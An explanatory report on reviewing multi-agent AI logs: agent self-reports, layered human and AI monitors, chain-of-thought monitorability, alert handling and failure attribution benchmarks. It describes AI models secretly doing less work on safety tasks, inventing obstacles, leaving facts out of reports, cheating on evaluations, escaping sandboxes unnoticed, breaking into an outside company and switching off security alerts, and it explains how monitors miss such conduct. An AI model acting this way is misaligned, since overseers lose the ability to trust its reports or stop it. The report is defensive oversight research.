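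This is a better use of summaries than replacing the transcripts with them, because the researchers can still read what happened. The main danger is that a serious case never reaches those 50. According to thezvi, the second stage lost most of the real problems in two of the report's tests while greatly reducing false alarms. That result covers the whole stage, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the summaries.

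The monitoring also skipped steps without tool calls, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model could use such steps to plan, or to persuade the user of something. The objection seems right, particularly for a record that someone may need later. In the storage job, a step in which the orchestrator decided that no usage check was necessary would contain no tool call. The company later extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

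GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of artificial attack transcripts that their systems pass on to a human reviewer. This would measure how many attacks are lost across all the filters and summaries combined. The storage company could run a smaller version of this test by adding a made-up payroll file deletion to copies of 100 transcripts and counting how many of the final summaries mention it. It should plant several kinds of event, because a summariser that includes payroll file deletions may still omit an inconspicuous request to an outside firm.

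### When the agent writes the summary

The orchestrator usually learns what B did from B's own report. It then summarizes the reports from A and B for the employee, so every report is written by an agent whose work is under review. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, such reports mentioned only about a tenth of an agent's actions.

More capable models don't reliably write better reports. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding, among other problems, that it was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2, but both of its models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI safety documentation cited in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

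#### Reports that choose the best result

An agent's final report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In the experiment with two unpublished papers, the agents had to review their own drafts with a subagent and several outside tools. On one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, but a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents gave this tool too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

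Someone who read only the final report would see a favourable review but not the unfavourable ones, which were in the log. A report should therefore list every check the agent ran, with its result. The log also showed that both agents had left more than half their budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it, and had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day.

The experts also found the papers hard to follow. One, David Africa, wrote that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found. Adding length and caveats does not necessarily make a report more honest, since a reader can overlook the one caveat that matters.

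#### Covert underperformance

OpenAI's November 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra is more troubling because some of the model's reports were wrong about basic facts. In safety research tasks, Astra reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes further cases. When a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In other cases, it removed test samples from a safety evaluation or narrowed the scope of an analysis without clearly telling the user why.

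OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. A hidden checklist measured how much of the work Astra completed. It completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The researchers then removed groups of runs to see what accounted for the gap:

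| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to hide reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Searching every transcript for a stated decision to hold back would have explained only 0.3 of the 5 points. Even the full record, including the model's reasoning, mostly lacked such a statement. Ethical doubts were a much better clue, but they don't prove that the model did less work, and a summariser might reasonably leave out a single hesitant remark.

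The same article reports that, in ordinary use by OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to reduce its help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. Given the results in the table, it probably held back more often than these figures show. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

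The researchers detected the gap by comparing performance on matched tasks, which they could not have done by reading a single run. A company that suspects a subagent of doing too little can give the same task to a different model. One OpenAI researcher did roughly this after a project had made no progress for several days with Astra, and the work moved quickly after the switch. An invented obstacle is easier to detect. If B reported that the storage service had refused access, B's log should contain the refusal. If it doesn't, either the report is wrong or the log is incomplete, and both are worth investigating.

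### A report that the orchestrator can check

An upward report should let the orchestrator, or a person, check each important claim without reading the whole run. B's report on the storage job could look like this:

```
Task         Delete the 4,000 files on A's list              Orchestrator 12
Deleted      3,800 files, confirmed by the storage service   B 2 to 3801
Handed on    200 files, to the outside firm's agent C        B 3802
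Unconfirmed  C replied "done" but sent no list of files      B 3803
Permission   Service account, no human approval              B 1
Reversible   No, "permanent" was switched on                 B 2 to 3801
Checks       None on whether anyone still uses the files     no record
Departures   Instructions did not mention an outside firm    Orchestrator 12
Doubts       A's list shows last change, not last use        A 9
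```

The right-hand column lists the log entries behind each line. The harness should fill in the counts, permission and confirmations from the log, not from B's account. B has to write its doubts itself, and the report should label them as B's words. The harness can fill in the checks if the company has defined which ones to run.

Required fields are useful even if an agent might lie in them. If a field for checks is required, B can't just leave the subject out, so it has to admit that it ran no usage check or make a false statement that someone can compare with the log. Required fields are useful in the same way for obstacles and unfinished work, which recent models have been prone to leave out.

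References to log entries also let readers recover details that summaries leave out. If the orchestrator tells the employee only that "the agents removed 4,000 files", with a reference to B's report, the employee can still find the request to C two steps down. Without the reference, anyone checking that sentence would have to start with the raw transcripts.

The orchestrator's harness can automatically confirm that every entry the report cites exists, that entries 2 to 3801 are deletions, and that their number matches the claim. It can't judge whether A's list supports the claim that nobody used the files, so a person or another model still has to read that record, but they don't have to read the 3,800 deletion entries.

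References don't show what B left out, so the harness should also list important logged actions that the report doesn't cite. If B had forgotten to mention C, the list would include a request to an outside company. The harness would need fixed rules for choosing these actions, because a list of every uncited file search would soon be as hard to read as the transcript.

Before a permanent deletion, B should send the same form with planned numbers in place of results, because a report at the end comes too late. The orchestrator or the employee would then see "None on whether anyone still uses the files" while the sales department still had its data.

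## Dividing the review between people and automated monitors

Someone has to read B's form before the deletion goes ahead. In a small company, that can be the employee who asked for the job. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, it would need about 350 full-time reviewers to spend ten seconds on each one. Such a company has to leave most of the reading to monitors, which are programs that read logs and raise alerts. Some apply fixed rules, while others are AI models that read a record and judge whether something looks wrong.

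People can use knowledge that isn't in the log. An employee who saw B's plan might remember that the sales department builds a report from the archive, or could phone and ask. Employees can also be held accountable for the decision, which a model can't be in any way that matters to the sales department. A person is also less likely than another model to share the agent's mistakes. Hidden instructions in a file may mislead both an agent and the AI monitor that reads the same file, but they probably won't mislead an employee.

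Monitors can cover every record and react within seconds. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that organisations took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to notice several incidents during AI testing in 2026. B's whole run took about four minutes. Monitors also cost much less than people, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitoring every use of tools by the model's customers takes significant computing power.

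### People who watch automation that is usually right

People who are given only the alerts may still read them poorly. During the Second World War, the British air force worried that radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one step a second and report its occasional two-step jumps. They noticed roughly 85% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 75% after that.

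People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the closest experiment to log review. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults the software missed. They caught about a third of them when the software's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it varied. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only task.

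None of these experiments used agent logs, and a log reviewer can reread a line or look something up. Still, the results suggest that reviewers should work in short shifts with no other tasks. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A company can do the same with invented alerts, as long as it labels them in the audit trail once the reviewer has responded.

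### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 10 of the million daily actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares this monitor with one that wrongly flags only 0.01%, assuming that a person takes five minutes to review each alert.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
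| Real alerts a day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 9% |
| Reading time a day | 834 hours | 9 hours |
| Harmful actions missed a day | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The company would need more than a hundred people to read the first monitor's alerts, but just over one to read the second's. Each monitor misses a harmful action every other day, or about 180 a year.

If the company can review only 500 of the first monitor's alerts a day and picks them at random, it will come across a real case about once every two days. A stricter monitor that caught only 80% of harmful actions but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless ones would raise 108 alerts a day. People could read them all and find up to eight real cases. So a monitor that misses more harmful actions can still protect the company better. The company could also have the first monitor rank its alerts and review only the top 500, which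 has the same effect as making the monitor stricter.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they missed 30% of the real cases among the second monitor's alerts, as people did in the luggage experiment, they would find between six and seven of the ten harmful actions.

The company also has to decide what counts as one alert. A monitor that flagged each of B's 3,800 deletions would make that day's other alerts hard to find. If the monitor groups alerts by trace identifier, reviewers get one alert for the job, with the number of deletions and a link to the list.

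### How well AI monitors do

METR argues in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that measuring how well monitors work could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs and what kind. Published results rarely show how many harmful actions a monitor catches when it raises almost no false alarms, which is the number a company would need most.

SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark by Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, gives agents an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, meaning it would rate a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Newer monitors are probably better, but they also watch more capable agents. The score averages over lenient and strict flagging thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many harmful runs the monitor would catch if it could wrongly flag only 0.01%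 of harmless ones.

#### Actions or reasoning

An important design choice is whether the monitor sees only the agent's actions or also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) compared three versions of a monitor based on GPT-5 Thinking. One saw the agent's tool calls, their results and its final answer, another saw only the reasoning, and the third saw everything.

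To score the monitors, the researchers needed cases where they knew what the agent had done without relying on its reasoning. They built them in three ways:

- Some coding tasks were impossible, so an agent whose code passed the tests must have cheated. The monitor had to notice the cheating.
- Agents answered the same question with and without some added information, such as a hint. If the addition changed the answers, the monitor had to find signs of its influence.
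- Some maths and physics problems had only a few known solution methods. When the agent got the right answer, the monitor had to find evidence that it had used one of them.

Each monitor's score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of other cases it leaves unflagged, so a monitor that guesses gets 0.25. The monitor given only the agent's actions did moderately well, the one given only its reasoning did significantly better, and the one given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also made agents easier to monitor. A company could therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer and get similar work with better monitoring, though this would take more computing power.

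Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't change when one model misbehaves more often than another. That makes it suitable for comparing models, but misleading for planning a review team. The two monitors in the table above would score almost the same:

```
1% wrongly flagged:      0.95 × 0.99   = 0.941
0.01% wrongly flagged:   0.95 × 0.9999 = 0.950
```

In many of the tests of misbehaviour, false alarms lowered the scores more than missed cases did. Some of these alarms were reasonable, because the monitor had flagged failed sabotage attempts in runs that the benchmark had labelled harmless. The researchers removed some of these cases. They hadn't adjusted the monitor to ordinary work, where they expect fewer false alarms. Their evidence that false alarms are manageable in practice is anecdotal and comes from OpenAI's own coding agents.

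The monitor missed more cases when an agent's tools had failed and the agent claimed to have finished anyway. An agent can tell such a lie with almost no reasoning, so its reasoning may contain no trace of it. Confirmations from the service itself are a better check on such claims.

#### What has changed since 2025

Reasoning has become weaker evidence. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. The card's tests, discussed in thezvi's *Astra is hard to monitor*, used the same three kinds of monitor. The monitor given only reasoning caught less than it had with the earlier model, partly because Astra writes less reasoning, while the monitor given only actions caught more. An OpenAI researcher said that monitors given both still worked reliably. In November, according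 to thezvi, the next version was even better at avoiding detection through its reasoning in some tests, but monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch the tested sabotage and escape attempts.

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability. However, OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that larger and more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Models that predict text better can solve more without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The study measured these two abilities rather than monitoring itself.

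The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, came to a similar view in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures:

- GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
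- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain an agent, a monitor saw only actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.
- In a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps.

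Monitoring actions worked better for Astra in OpenAI's tests and worse for Mythos 5.2 in AISI's, but the tests used different models and tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. A likely explanation is that monitoring actions works well when harm requires several unusual steps, and badly when a few ordinary-looking steps are enough. B's deletions are an example of the latter. According to thezvi, OpenAI's monitors also mostly failed to flag Astra's covert underperformance on safety research. Each step could look normal in that case too.

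AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when an agent can't easily hide the behaviour or needs long reasoning to carry it out. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Companies should therefore save reasoning and let monitors read it, but should not treat clean reasoning as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### A layered arrangement

No person or automated monitor is both cheap enough to review everything and reliable enough to trust alone, so companies combine them. Inc. Russia describes one product, Watcher, which Apollo Research launched in February 2026. It checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person.

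The storage company could use three layers. Ordinary software applies fixed rules to every record, an AI monitor reads the records they select, and people read the monitor's alerts and a random sample. In the figures below, the rules select 2% of records, including nine of the ten harmful actions. The AI monitor catches 95% of those nine and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless records it reads.

| Layer | Reads each day | Passes on | Harmful actions included |
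|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1,000,000 records | 20,000 | 9 of 10 |
| AI monitor | 20,000 records | About 109 alerts | 8 or 9 |
| People | 109 alerts and 100 random records | Cases to stop or investigate | Depends on the reviewers |

The AI monitor in this example makes fifty times as many false flags per record as the better monitor in the earlier table, yet people receive about the same number of alerts because the rules have already removed most of the harmless records. The rules also fail to select one of the ten harmful actions, so the AI monitor never checks it.

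Rules are best for facts that software can check exactly. The company could use them to select every permanent deletion, every payment, every request to a new outside service and every use of unusually broad permissions. Each of B's deletions looked harmless alone, so some rules should count actions across a whole trace and pause a job at, say, 100 permanent deletions.

The AI monitor could then read the paused job and answer a narrow question, such as which record shows that nobody uses these files. If it finds no such record, it sends the job to a person, along with references to the relevant records. Guan and colleagues found that asking agents follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers, substantially improved detection in many of their tests. The monitor could ask B why it considers the files unused. B's answer would not be independent evidence, but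 it might mention the date the files were last changed and help the reviewer find the mistake.

A person should make the final decision because somebody has to check with the other departments. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the job and enough time to use it. If a manager expects each approval within a minute, the reviewer will soon approve almost everything.

#### What the random sample is for

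Alerts show only what the rules and the AI monitor can detect. People also need to read a random sample of the records that raised no alert, to estimate what both miss.

The sample won't find the rare harmful actions themselves. In the example, the two layers together miss about 1.45 of them a day among almost a million records. A sample of 100 records a day would contain one about once every 19 years:

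```
999,891 records ÷ (1.45 missed × 100 read) = about 6,900 days
```

If reviewers took all 100 records from those that the rules had selected and the AI monitor had cleared, they would find a missed case a little less than once a year. That is still slow, and it would leave the rules untested. A company can split the sample between the two groups if it calculates the results for each separately.

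Random samples are much better at finding common problems that nobody has written a rule for. If 1% of records contained a claim that an agent had checked something when it hadn't, a month's sample of 3,000 records would turn up about 30 examples. If reviewers found none, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. With a million actions a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 false claims each day.

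For rare and serious events, planted cases are a faster test. AISI used known cases when it studied cheating by AI models in security tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five models tested tried to cheat, and they admitted it less than half the time when asked. AISI paired an AI monitor with manual review. It says it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by checking it against cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. This is sensible because people may also overlook the subtlest cases, which would make a monitor tested only on the cases they found look better than it is.

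### Using the same model as agent and monitor

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The simplest arrangement is to use the same model for both roles. That model is capable enough to follow the agent's work, and the company doesn't have to send its logs to another AI provider.

The disadvantage is that both copies may make the same mistake. Suppose B's model confuses "not changed" with "not used" in one job out of 100. A monitor that misses this mistake 5% of the time would let it through in one job out of 2,000. If the monitor is a copy of B's model and repeats the confusion half the time, it would let the mistake through in one job out of 200. The log would show that two agents had agreed, which could make an investigator more confident than the evidence justifies.

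Switching to another company's model helps only partly. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A cheaper, weaker model can be a reasonable monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a weak model monitored a strong agent better when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. It is less clear whether this holds for agents that write little reasoning.

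The storage company can test the choice by collecting mistakes that B's model has made and counting how many each candidate monitor misses. It should choose the monitor that misses the fewest, even if another has a better general score. If it has to use B's model, it can at least run the monitor without B's conversation and show it the log instead of B's summary. Fixed rules are valuable here because they can't share a model's misunderstanding, although the people who write them can build the same misunderstanding into the rules.

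### OpenAI's alerts after July 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made AI monitoring a main part of its response. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes monitors that read agents' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aimed to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered all such internal deployments.

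The alerts are supposed to work like this:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
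4. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the page quickly.

The third step is the best part of the plan because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. But if only 9% of severe alerts were real, as in the earlier example, staff would have to rule out about ten false alerts for every real one or pause work unnecessarily. They might then want to make the monitor less sensitive, which would mean fewer pauses but more missed problems.

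OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, already knowing what had happened. A page also might not have been enough, since other monitoring had raised an alert about agents' activity on June 27 and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The new pause rule addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

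AI monitors may themselves be unreliable. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the break-in. The investigators had to use AI models to analyse the huge logs, and Greenblatt found that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Kahn concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning may not be very effective, and that access controls and real-time network monitoring are more sensible.

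Greenblatt's experience is weaker evidence against alerts than Kahn suggests, because reconstructing how hundreds of agents interacted is much harder than noticing that one run deserves attention. But the person who answers an alert has only 30 minutes and will probably rely on the monitor's explanation, so they could dismiss a real attack if that explanation is overconfident. The alert should therefore link to the original records.

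Others worry that OpenAI depends too much on a source of evidence that is getting weaker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or evade monitors (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now" (reported by The Stack). The software developer Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools, and thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic had watched their networks too loosely (quoted by Inc. Russia). OpenAI's plan does include tighter network controls and independent sensors, so the disagreement is mainly about which layer to trust most. Network controls seem safer to rely on because they don't depend on what an agent writes. However, they would not have helped in the storage job,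 since B connected only to services it was allowed to use.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, but if this counted as a severe alert, the response took far longer than the plan allows.

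Even a response within 30 minutes would be too late for B, which finished in four, so permanent deletions need a check before they run. In Codex's auto-review mode, another model reads any tool call that needs special permission and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. But B's service account already had permission to delete, so the storage company would have to require a review for permanent deletions as well as for calls that need special permission.

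Alerts also have to reach someone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. Companies should send alerts through an account that agents can't change, and send regular test alerts so that responders notice if alerts stop arriving.

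## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When the sales report fails, the company knows something went wrong but not which agent to fix. Failure attribution means using the record to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. The investigator has the whole run and knows how it ended, unlike a monitor looking for harmful actions.

Most research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. The steps before it stay the same, and the later steps change in response. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest is the decisive error:

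```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if
    Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The decisive error is the decisive mistake with the smallest t
```

The storage job succeeded by the usual measure, because the agents deleted the files and cut the bill. The investigator has to define failure some other way, such as the loss of a file that somebody still needed. The orchestrator, A and B could then each be called the cause. The orchestrator never asked anyone to check whether the files were in use. A took "old" to mean "unchanged for a year". B permanently deleted the sales file because it was on A's list. Correcting any one of these steps would probably have saved the file.

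If leaving out the check was a mistake, the orchestrator's instruction is the decisive error, because it came first. If it wasn't a mistake, the decisive error may be A's search. The definition can't settle this, because it applies only after someone has decided which steps were mistakes. Without that decision, the first instruction would count as the decisive error in almost every failure, since a detailed enough instruction could usually have prevented the failure.

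Researchers use different rules to choose the step that caused the failure in such cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, choose the instruction if it already contained the error and the receiving agent only carried it out. When a tool returns misleading evidence, the annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) choose the step that called the tool if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread the result. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable.

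| Rule | Likely answer in the storage job |
|---|---|
| The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the file | The orchestrator's instruction to A |
| A faulty instruction that the receiving agent carried out | The orchestrator's instruction to B |
| The first step that misread a sound search result | B's decision to treat unchanged files as unused |
| The point at which the loss became inevitable | B's permanent deletion |

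Each answer is defensible, so an attribution should always state the rule behind it.

### The first benchmarks

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test whether a language model could find the decisive error. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, most of them attempts to answer questions that required web searches or work with files. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs.

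The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly above the 11.6% expected from choosing a step at random. All three figures are averages across both kinds of log and across tests where the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

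Two other studies from 2025, MAST and TRAIL, classified failures. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MAST as a catalogue of problems with understanding the task, planning, using tools and checking results. MAST also has a category for misalignment between agents, which fits the handover from A to B quite well. But it labels whole runs, so it can't be used to test whether a method finds the right step, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes. TRAIL labels errors turn by turn, and in its tests even strong models that accept long inputs struggled to debug traces.

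### Accuracy in 2026

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) provide the best like-for-like comparison in *CoLFA*. They ran ten earlier methods and their own on all 184 Who&When logs with two models, and supplied the correct answer to each task. They compared fewer methods with a third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the share of logs in which each method identified the exact step that caused the failure.

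| Method | Model | Assembled teams (126 logs) | Magentic-One (58 logs) | All 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.3-Flash | 13% | 3% | 10% |
| One step at a time | GLM-5.3-Flash | 36% | 19% | 30% |
| CORRECT, which adds error patterns from past failures | GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 26% | 45% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 55% | 29% | 47% |
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40% | 3% | 28% |
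| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52% | 33% | 46% |

The best of the original methods scored about 20% on the same logs in 2025 when given the correct answers, so accuracy has more than doubled. CoLFA got only four more logs right than CORRECT, but it used about a third as much text. Switching CoLFA to Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no difference, which suggests that something other than the model's ability now limits the score.

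Someone investigating the storage job has no answer key. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called EMFA without one. Using GPT-4o, EMFA found the exact step that caused the failure in 50% of the logs from assembled teams and 33% of those from Magentic-One. Some of the competing methods' scores come from other papers, so EMFA's lead is less certain than its own score.

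The newest models do fairly well without a special method but are still unreliable. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. Longer logs are harder. LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. CoLFA's best result there was 24%, and it came within five steps of the labelled error in 36% of the runs.

### How the methods work

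#### Reading the whole log

The simplest method is to give a model the task and the log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. The log needs step numbers and each agent's name and messages in order, preferably with the inputs each agent saw. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers and a short version of the annotators' guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose from 6% to 24%. The original prompt therefore probably made models look worse than they were.

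A model's internal activity may also contain information about a failure that is missing from its answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the logs from assembled teams, while the model's own answers were right for at most 14%. This approach needs labelled failures and access to the model's internals, so it won't work with most commercial models.

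#### Encoding the steps as a sequence

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, use a language model only to turn text into numbers, and train a much smaller network to find the error:

1. An embedding model converts the text of each step, and the name of the agent that took it, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so its representation of each step reflects what came before and after.
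3. An attention layer compares every step with every other, giving extra weight to pairs by the same or similar agents.
4. The network scores each step, adjusts the score for sudden changes and for the step's position in the run, and picks the highest.

StepFinder takes about 0.6 seconds for a short log, compared with 2.9 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model's answers. It needs only the text and agent name for each step, but someone has to label many failures to train it, so a company with only one lost sales file wouldn't have the data to do so.

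In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on TracerTraj, a different set of failures. StepFinder found the right step in 53% of cases, against 21% for a model that read the whole log. Their own trained network, ASCon, reached 63% by also representing how the agents interact. However, software produced TracerTraj's labels, partly by inserting errors. A trained network may have learned to recognise inserted errors, which would help it less with natural ones.

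#### Following handoffs and the spread of errors

The step where a failure becomes visible often just passes on an earlier error. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. Both the paper's method and the benchmark's annotators identified step 16 as the source of the error, while an investigator who looked only at the final answer would have chosen step 19.

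CoLFA selects the steps that helped to form the final result:

1. It takes every step by the agent that produced the result.
2. It finds the last other agent to act and traces how that agent produced what it handed over. It follows recorded handoffs and details that recur across steps, such as a number or an identifier.
3. It adds the steps in which the remaining agents supplied instructions or inputs.
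4. It gives a model these steps and a brief overview of the whole run, with references in place of repeated text. The model chooses the decisive error from the selected steps.

In the storage job, the orchestrator wrote the final report, and B was the last other agent to appear in the company's log. The sales file's path appears in both A's list and B's deletion, so CoLFA could link the two even without a recorded handoff. If the log contained only hashes of each tool call's arguments, CoLFA could not make this link.

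The selection can also leave out the error. In LongRCA's runs with several agents, CoLFA kept about half of the steps, and these included the labelled error 79% of the time, so the model could not choose the right step in the other 21%.

EMFA instead models how the error spreads. It finds the step where the failure appears, works backwards through the information that step used, and labels where an error enters, changes, passes on or gets corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidates, and a model predicts, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

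#### Changing a step and rerunning

Even with a corrected list from A, B might have run its own search and deleted the sales file anyway. DoVer tests such corrections by running the agents again:

1. A model divides the log into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carried it out.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspect step and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into a change to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to a subagent.
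4. The software restores the state just before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue.

DoVer turned 18% of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its hypotheses about the causes of failures, leaving many unresolved even after a rerun. DoVer doesn't change the subagents, so it could test a clearer instruction to a subagent but not a better search tool.

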